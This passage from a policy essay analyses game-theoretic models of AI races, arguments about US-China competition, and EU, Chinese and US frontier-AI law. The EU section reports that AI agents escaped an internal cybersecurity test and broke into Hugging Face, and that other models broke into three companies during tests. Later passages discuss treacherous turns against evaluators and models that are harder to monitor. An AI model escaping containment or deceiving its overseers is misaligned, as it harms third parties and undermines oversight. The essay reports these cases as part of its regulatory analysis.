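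All of this assumes that the teams know how to reach a safety level of 0.8. If Yampolskiy is right about superintelligence, no delay would let them reach that level, and a shared minimum of 0.8 would amount to a ban.

### When regulating a race helps or harms

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled a race between two developers over many rounds. In each round, each developer works either safely or unsafely. Safe work has a small cost and moves at speed 1, while unsafe work moves at a higher speed, v. The developers earn a small benefit in every round, and whoever finishes first takes a much larger prize. A developer that always works unsafely has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. One that works unsafely half the time has half that probability. Unsafe work also has a chance of being detected in each round, and a developer that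 is caught earns nothing for that round.

The model has 100 developers, who tend to copy whoever is earning the most. Some always act safely, some always act unsafely, and others start safely and then do whatever their opponent did last.

When the prize is large and close, it outweighs everything earned along the way. Two safe developers share a prize B after W rounds, which is worth B/(2W) per round to each. Two unsafe developers finish v times as fast, which raises the average to vB/(2W), but they keep the prize only with probability 1 − p. The two therefore do better by both being safe if p > 1 − 1/v. But a safe developer who meets an unsafe one gets no prize, so safe behaviour spreads only if p > 1 − 1/(3v).

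If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, the danger makes developers work safely without a rule. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off working safely but end up working unsafely, so regulation helps. Below 33%, they do better by taking the risk, and a rule against it would leave them worse off. When Han and colleagues added more competitors, the range in which regulation helps grew, and the range in which developers worked safely without a rule disappeared.

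If the prize is a long way off, the benefits from each round matter more and safe behaviour usually wins. Developers may then be too cautious, and the paper recommends encouraging them to take risks.

These conclusions depend on what the model counts as a loss. It measures welfare by the developers' average earnings, and a disaster takes away only what they have won. The paper finds similar results when a disaster also hits the other competitors, but the model includes nobody outside the race. This is why a 30% chance of disaster can be worth accepting for speed. That risk might be acceptable if the disaster were a company's bankruptcy, but hardly if it killed bystanders. The more useful lesson is that regulators need some idea of the risk before they can tell whether a rule will help.

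An experiment with human players supports one part of both models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which had language models play such a game, describes the rules. A safe move advances a player by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds, then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. Every unsafe choice adds to the risk of losing everything at the end. Such a game lasts nine rounds on average and includes no parliaments or armies, so it is weak evidence about states. But it suggests that people cut corners to catch up even when nobody has told them that this is rational.

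### Models from 2026

Some newer models find more room for restraint. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, gave two states a choice between pausing work on superintelligence and racing on with a 15% risk of catastrophe. They set the benefit of a safe win at 1 and let the cost of catastrophe be larger than that. Four situations can arise:

- If both states fear catastrophe enough, each pauses whatever the other does.
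- If both fear defeat more, both race. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- In between, each will pause if it trusts the other to do the same, and otherwise race.
- If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up.

In the third situation, diplomacy can work without changing what either side wants, because both already prefer a joint pause to a joint race. Roussel and colleagues also find that uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible makes pausing more attractive. They concede that the conditions for a joint pause look narrow now but argue that growing fear of AI is widening them. Two of the seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. This affiliation doesn't affect the mathematics, but the claim about growing fear is harder to check. It rests on government actions, expert statements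 and opinion polls, and the last two are only indirect evidence of what governments think.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no finish line. Two firms develop AI indefinitely, and each can change its speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

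If this risk is low, the firms cannot permanently hold their speed to that of safety research, because each gains by going faster. If it is high, holding to that speed is stable and racing at top speed isn't. In the middle range both are stable, and the firms may race only because each expects the other to. The cutoffs between these ranges are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is how fast its rival's progress lowers them. If g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, so firms can agree to go slowly at lower levels of risk.

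Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance made a one-round race safer. In a continuing race, however, a firm holds back partly because its rival would notice if it pulled ahead and would respond. Fudenberg and Koh show that hiding new models until release makes such restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before anyone reacts. Their result is more relevant to regulation, since inspections are repeated and both sides have time to respond to what they learn.

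In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies the value of rules that bind everyone. Gan models three labs in the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the labs race, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research chosen to suit all three, it lasts 69 months and the risk is about 4%. If one lab adopts the limit alone, the others slow down only partly, and much of the benefit is lost. The comparison illustrates how the incentives work but doesn't predict outcomes, because the 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

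*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same approach to a leading country and a follower six months behind. Here some one-sided rules do backfire. A cap on the leader's monthly risk lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the overall chance of one. The cap slows the leader most near the end, letting the follower catch up when AI is most dangerous. Rules that spread the delay more evenly over the period avoid this problem.

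A one-sided pause does much better. The follower gets about four-fifths of its early progress by learning from the leader, so it slows down when the leader stops and needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. A 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts the total risk from 80% to 29%, and a joint pause would cut it to 27%. A joint pause could last longer, though, while the leader would lose its place if it paused alone for more than a year. As in the safety-floor example, the leader can show restraint without losing to its rival, provided that the restraint uses up no more than its lead.

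Gan also finds that agreements weaken over time. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that secretly broke the agreement would need 12 months to catch up at the start but less than six after two years. In the main example, both countries have reason to comply until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about month 32.

The risk figures above depend heavily on the assumption that all danger stops once the first country finishes. Under that assumption, a joint 24-month pause lowers the risk to 7%. If the second country keeps going until it also finishes, the risk is 79%.

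### Whether there is a race to win

Armstrong and colleagues assume a race with one finish line, one winner and one round. Later models relax the single-round assumption fairly easily. The other two assumptions matter more, because teams feel pressure to cut corners on safety when they believe that whoever finishes second loses.

Two American law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), reject that belief in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, published by the law and security site Lawfare. They argue that AI competition has no equivalent of landing on the Moon, and that a country could win for good only by permanently disabling its rival, through conquest or the threat of annihilation. They think politicians who want such a victory should say so.

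Arbel and Tokson also argue that leads don't last, because knowledge spreads to competitors. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and revealed little about how it worked. Its success still showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Companies also train their models on the outputs of other companies' models. Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges of this kind with its own models to three Chinese developers, who used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Arbel and Tokson admit that leads in some technologies have lasted for decades, such as stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those technologies depend on factories and practical skill, which are harder to copy than an algorithm.

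If they are right, e should be well below 1, because whoever comes second loses little. The leader could then take more safety precautions with the same lead. But leaks of AI knowledge also shrink the lead, Δ, which lowers s = Δ/e. So leaks are a good argument that racing is pointless, but a weaker one that a front-runner can safely slow down alone.

Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society who spent many years working in China, rejects the fear that China would race on if the United States slowed. He calls it "complete BS" in the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. He thinks Beijing mainly wants AI that is good enough to use throughout its economy, and says it aims to reach about 70% of industry within four or five years. He estimates that China spends $50–80 billion a year on AI and the United States more than a trillion.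 He says China already regulates AI more heavily than Europe does, and that it turned down American chips about twice as good as its own so that its chipmakers would have customers. He argues that a country in a hurry to build human-level AI would have bought those chips, so the two countries are running "different races".

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly attributes Chinese developers' choices to shortages and to Beijing's priorities. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see little of the secrecy that marked the nuclear arms race. They cite the AI-governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people and organisations tied to the United States were almost entirely responsible for creating and spreading the story that China is racing to superintelligence.

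Newer evidence makes this less clear. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to catch up with Anthropic on self-improving AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a blog post from November, says the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The same month, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, though it didn't call for slowing down. The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies now believe in human-level AI but not yet in superintelligence.

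Graylin himself says that one or two Chinese labs think the way American labs do. His evidence shows that Beijing hasn't prioritized frontier AI so far, but not what it would do if an American pause gave it a chance to take the lead. Much of the regulation he describes consists of rules on labelling and content, which do little to limit how capable a model can become.

### Whether self-improving AI would create a finish line

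The best reply to the claim that an AI race has no finish line is that the first country to achieve recursive self-improvement might advance too fast for others to catch up. Rendall and colleagues describe how this could give one state a decisive advantage, perhaps by letting it find an enemy's submarines or build an impenetrable missile defence. They note that others doubt this, because spies could steal the technology and countermeasures could protect nuclear forces.

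Arbel and Tokson answer the objection by arguing that a lasting lead would require exponential growth. They expect diminishing returns instead, with chips and electricity as the final limits. China added far more generating capacity in 2024 than the United States did. Graylin similarly argues that even a brilliant machine needs data and physical experiments to discover anything new, and that experiments take time.

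Both replies are stronger for medicine or manufacturing than for software, where an AI can test an idea in minutes. The evidence for diminishing returns also comes mostly from a period when people did the research. Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents may already be an early stage of self-improvement.

A follower a few months behind may also not stay close in capability. If AI capability, on some fixed measure, doubles every year, a six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. By speeding up this growth, self-improvement could turn an ordinary lead into a decisive one even if the gap in time never grew. Nobody knows how fast capability would double or for how long.

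A government can start racing because of a mistaken belief about losing, since e in the model reflects what each team believes losing would mean. Arbel and Tokson warn that talk of a race can bring one about, because each side treats the other's investment as proof of hostile intent. Rendall and colleagues add that the first to build a superintelligence might lose control of it, in which case being first would win nothing. They quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might still accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" if they thought the alternative was falling behind. A team with e = 1 in the 2013 model also accepts a high risk to avoid losing, and with a lead of 0.3 that risk is 70%.

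## AI laws in force in the European Union and China

The European Union and China both want to compete in AI, and both already regulate it. Their laws mostly cover systems that companies sell or offer to the public today. They therefore test the more modest claim that governments can regulate AI that is less capable than people.

### European rules for the largest models

The EU's AI Act sorts general-purpose AI models into two tiers. The lower tier begins at 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) of training compute for models that can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Developers in this tier must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

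The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk". According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, part of an official online guide to the Act, the law presumes that a model belongs in this tier once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). Ten thousand chips, each doing a quadrillion operations a second, would take about twelve days to reach that total. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is equally capable. It must update the threshold when necessary, because efficiency gains let developers do more with the same compute.

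Under a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a developer should notify the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it. Article 55, which the firm also reproduces, further requires the developer to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists risks including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

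Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet these duties. Companies that sign it agree to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, send the AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market, and usually let outside evaluators test it. The Code also sets deadlines for a first incident report, such as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta signed nothing. Meta must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it does.

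The duties began in August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, several hundred times what Boeing paid over the door plug blowout. The office can also restrict access to the European market and fine a company for refusing an information request (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

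### GPT-5.6 Sol and the Hugging Face attack

GPT-5.6 Sol was one of OpenAI's frontier models, so its training very probably used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If so, OpenAI had to notify the AI Office, perhaps while training was still under way, and then test the model for risks such as cyberattacks. Because OpenAI had signed the Code, it also had to send the AI Office a report on the model by its release.

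In July 2026, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for open-weight models. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and said that an autonomous agent had carried out the whole attack. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026).

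It is not entirely clear whether the law required OpenAI to report this. The Act's definition of a serious incident (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025) covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in at a software company doesn't obviously fit any of these. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did have to report this incident, but that the duty may not cover similar ones in future.

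It is harder to determine whether the Act covers the unreleased model. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market, but Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that "may stem from the development" of a model. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that the Act didn't apply. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers already dispute how far the Act covers the summer's incidents.

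OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack, but accounts differ on when. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three companies during tests, both informed them before going public (Euronext, *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). In either case, the Commission depended on the companies to report the incidents.

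Companies don't always report incidents formally. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI filed no incident report on another security failure, known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out that the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so fear of self-incrimination is a poor excuse for not filing.

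### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers before the AI Office, describes the office's approach until then as very cooperative.

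In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that requests had covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post summarising a Euronews report. By late November the Commission had also asked both companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

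The AI Office has used its power to ask questions. By early December it had not announced any fine or any order to withdraw a model. Four months is a short time for a fine, since the FAA took twenty in the Boeing case, but the AI Office has so far done nothing comparable to the immediate grounding of the aircraft.

### What the omnibus delayed

While the AI Office prepared to enforce one part of the Act, the EU postponed the duties on "high-risk" systems, which are those for sensitive uses such as hiring or credit scoring. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments signed in July, moved the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

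The amendments also weakened some duties. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, but they must take measures to support that knowledge. Registration became simpler for systems that companies judge not to be high-risk after all. Most of the Act's direct requirements no longer apply to AI in machinery, which will get equivalent rules under a separate law. Developers of generative systems already on the market got four more months to add machine-readable marks to their output.

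The official reasons are partly practical. Technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. Gao notes that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point was. But competitiveness also mattered from the start. According to Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Commission wanted to cut administrative burdens by at least 25% by 2029, and by 35% for small and medium-sized firms. Reuters' *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027* (2025) described the proposal as an attempt to cut red tape, boost competitiveness and head off criticism from large technology companies. Parliament approved the final package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*).

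This is some evidence that competition wears down regulation, but less than it first appears. The amendments kept the main duties on systemic-risk models and widened the AI Office's authority over systems built on them. They also added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The delays mainly help companies that make or use ordinary AI products. If fear of losing a race to superintelligence had driven the changes, the rules on frontier models would probably have been weakened first.

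The EU may also find frontier rules easier to keep because most of the companies they bind are American, so it gives up little by having them. The rules apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, so they in effect set a common minimum safety standard for companies that want European customers. Enforcing them could, however, bring pressure from the United States. After the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Donald Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. Nobody yet knows whether the Commission would fine an American AI developer under that kind of pressure.

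### China's registration and labelling rules

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Unlike the EU's rules, China's mainly target the content AI systems produce for the public. Most are issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also controls online content.

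China's main regulation on generative AI is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. It covers services offered to the public in mainland China and leaves out models that a company only develops or uses internally. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register the algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). In practice, the provider of almost any public chatbot must finish this process before launch. The CAC had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025.

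A 2024 technical document, the basis for a national standard that took effect in November 2025, describes the assessment. It lists 31 risks, including incitement against the state, discrimination and theft of trade secrets. The company must check at least 4,000 random samples of its training data by hand, and 96% of them must be acceptable. It then asks the model at least 1,000 test questions, and 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions. To stop companies from making their models refuse everything, the document limits refusals to 5% of permitted questions about subjects such as Chinese history and politics.

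These standards are clear and an official can check them, but they suit harms that society can tolerate occasionally. The sample can include as few as 300 forbidden questions. By the rule of thumb for tests with no failures, a model that refused all 300 might still answer about 1% of such questions. That rate would matter if the questions asked how to make a pathogen, though it hardly matters for political jokes.

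China's labelling rules took effect in September 2025. Providers must add a visible label to AI-generated content that could mislead people, and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Online platforms must check for the hidden label. If they find none but detect signs of AI, they mark the content as suspected AI output. A user can ask for content without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a record for at least six months. The EU's transparency rules of August 2026 also require visible labels and machine-readable marks.

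Chinese officials enforce the content rules through registration and campaigns. The CAC reported that in the first phase of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, it acted against more than 3,500 AI products and removed over 960,000 items of content. Many of the targets were small apps, such as those for cloning voices or undressing people in photographs. The CAC can evidently find products and take them down, though the figures are its own and don't measure how many offenders it missed.

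China has also softened its rules to help its industry. The first draft of the Interim Measures, from April 2023, required generated content to be true and accurate, a standard no language model could be guaranteed to meet. The final version requires providers only to take effective measures to improve accuracy. It also added the exemption for research and development and language encouraging innovation. It kept the content controls, presumably because the Communist Party values them more than a lead of a few months in AI.

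### Frontier risks in Chinese rules

Chinese documents do address loss of control, mostly as advice. The 2024 technical document tells providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but none of its numerical tests measures those abilities. In September 2025, Chinese standards bodies working under the CAC published version 2.0 of a voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework. It discusses AI that escapes human control and the spread of knowledge about weapons, and recommends safeguards such as emergency shutdown.

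An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, wrote AI safety into a national statute. Under its article on AI, the state is to support algorithms and computing infrastructure and to strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision, but the article sets no limit on model capabilities.

China's binding 2023 ethics-review measures require a second review by outside experts for research on highly autonomous decision systems intended for use where safety or health is at risk. This rule applies during research, before anyone offers a product. But because it depends on the intended use, a developer of a general-purpose model could plausibly say that it has no such use in mind.

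### Which of the four steps work

| Step | EU, systemic-risk models | China, public generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a standard | In force, but unclear on which incidents count | In force, with pass marks for content |
| Checking compliance | Requests for documents; no announced evaluation of a model | Assessment and registration before launch |
| Tracing a breach | Relied on the companies' own disclosures | Hidden labels name the provider of labelled content |
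| Correcting or punishing | Powers in force; no announced fine or withdrawal | Frequent for content and small apps |

China has very few provisions that specifically address frontier risks, and most of those are voluntary.

Checking is currently the weakest part of the European system. In an open letter, three civil-society groups, supported by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, point out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results, as Uuk reports. In July the AI Office had 34 people in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its safety team, so its first round of requests went to roughly one company per compliance official. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts. Officials have also had to negotiate for access to frontier models, and found Anthropic harder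 to deal with than OpenAI (The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*). The AI Office can now require such access, which should help if it has enough people who know what to look for.

In the Hugging Face case, the tracing went well partly by luck, because the agents ran on OpenAI's own systems and the company was willing to identify them. China's labels also depend on cooperation, since they help to trace content only if nobody removes them. They don't help to trace an agent that breaks into a server, because it produces no labelled content.

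These gaps all appear technically possible to close. The EU could hire more inspectors and define a serious incident more clearly, and China could add tests for dangerous abilities to an assessment companies must already complete. The record supports the claim that governments can regulate AI below human level where they have tried hardest, which in China is content. The EU has written rules for the dangers of frontier models but has not yet shown that it can make a company change a model.

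### What would apply to human-level AI

Much of the current European law would apply to a human-level system. The compute threshold has no upper limit, and the list of risks already includes loss of control. The Commission can also consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when it designates a systemic risk, according to the AI Act Service Desk. Fines and information requests would still work because they target companies. China's registration system would give officials a chance to stop a human-level service before its public launch.

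The tests would carry over less well. China's assessment mostly judges single answers, but a human-level agent could do harm through a long series of steps that each look harmless. The EU leaves more room for new methods, but a model could still fool its evaluators with a treacherous turn, behaving well until it is able to act against them. The Commission seems to have noticed the problem, since it has asked about models that are harder to monitor.

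A bigger gap concerns systems that never reach the market. The most valuable use of a human-level system might be recursive self-improvement inside the company that built it. China's Interim Measures leave out internal use, and the EU's exemption for development might cover much of it. A company could therefore pass through the most dangerous period before either law fully applied. Legislators could close this gap by imposing duties on companies that train systems or use them internally. Whether they would depends on politics, because such a rule would slow a company's research as well as its sales.

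Excluding a developer from the European market may also become a weaker sanction as AI becomes more capable. Banning a chatbot would inconvenience Europeans somewhat, but banning a system that could do most office work would put European firms at a serious disadvantage. The developer could also decide that a head start in research was worth more than European customers. The EU can do little about a company that does not need to sell there, while the governments of the countries where frontier developers build their models still have authority over the developers' offices, staff and data centres.

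## American AI law and the argument from China

Most frontier developers are based in the United States, so its government can regulate them more directly than any other government can. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models. Opponents of such a law often argue that it would help China overtake the United States.

### How the argument shaped federal policy

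President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training the largest models to notify the government and share their safety test results. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later ordered officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. Companies made the same case. OpenAI warned the government that March of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". The law professor Gilad Abiri quotes this warning among many other examples in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

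Opponents of state AI laws soon used the argument too. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, a form of federal preemption. Abiri notes that supporters warned the United States would lose the race with China without the moratorium. The Senate's version would have withheld federal broadband money from states that regulated AI. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Several senators objected mainly that Congress would be blocking state protections, including those for children, without passing any of its own, so the vote doesn't show that they had stopped worrying about China.

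On 11 December 2025, Trump tried to bypass Congress with an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and again threatened some of their broadband money. The order cited a race with foreign adversaries as a reason. Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* describes it as controversial even among Republicans, and Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) calls it a challenge to voters in states of both parties, "from California to South Dakota". An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force would have to win in court.

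### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must:

- publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it;
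- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger;
- send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally;
- refrain from punishing employees who report serious dangers.

A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

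Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act just over a week after Trump's order. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires a published safety framework, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The version the legislature first passed would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul's negotiators removed that ban and brought the law close to California's.

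*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. California's governor vetoed one of the stricter bills in 2024. Illinois has since become the third state with a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). AEI is a free-market think tank, but it considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

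So competition with China has not prevented states from regulating AI, though the laws they passed are light. Companies largely write their own standards, and the states depend on them to report incidents. The maximum fines are small for companies this large, and neither law lets an official order a dangerous model off the market.

### Federal bills in 2026

Federal attitudes began to change in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. Until then, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the administration had dealt with AI safety mainly by trying to preempt state laws.

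In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it combined federal duties for frontier developers with a three-year preemption of state laws. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that its preemption was so broad that the draft would do more harm than good. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

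Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that increase with the size of the developer:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on it by the time of release and report critical safety incidents.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and pass an independent audit every year.
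- With revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, it must also hire a federally licensed verifier, which can see its unredacted records at any time.

A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days under a provisional order and 90 days under a final one. A final order can be renewed only on a new finding.

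| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force from January 2027 | Not passed |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly for large developers |
| Officials can suspend a model | No | No | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risk |
| Largest civil fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $10 million per violation per day |

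The power to suspend a model would be the nearest American equivalent to the FAA's power to ground aircraft. It would also cover models that a company uses only internally, which European and Chinese law may not. The checks on models are less convincing, because developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. The bill's sponsors evidently see this danger, since they want annual reports to Congress on whether verifiers are independent of the industry. Verifiers would also have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and there is no agreed way to do that.

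The July bill preempted state rules only on the catastrophic risks it covered. According to Rep. Trahan's office, this won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the draft. The June draft had included protections for whistleblowers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the July bill gave them no way to report a violation. A revision dated 19 November would let federal officials order developers to correct faults and would leave stronger state laws in force.

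On the same day, a Republican and two Democrats in the House published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and would include civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Sara Jacobs, one of the Democratic sponsors, called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office. The sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

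In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that developers submit advanced models to federal testing before release. In September 2026 they pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Other senators were negotiating a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that bipartisan talks had stalled. In the House, eleven AI bills had left committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress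 ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### The president, the trade regulator and the new Congress

Trump's position has moved back and forth. On 14 September 2026 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The November remarks don't rule out a law, but they tie how strict it can be to competition with China.

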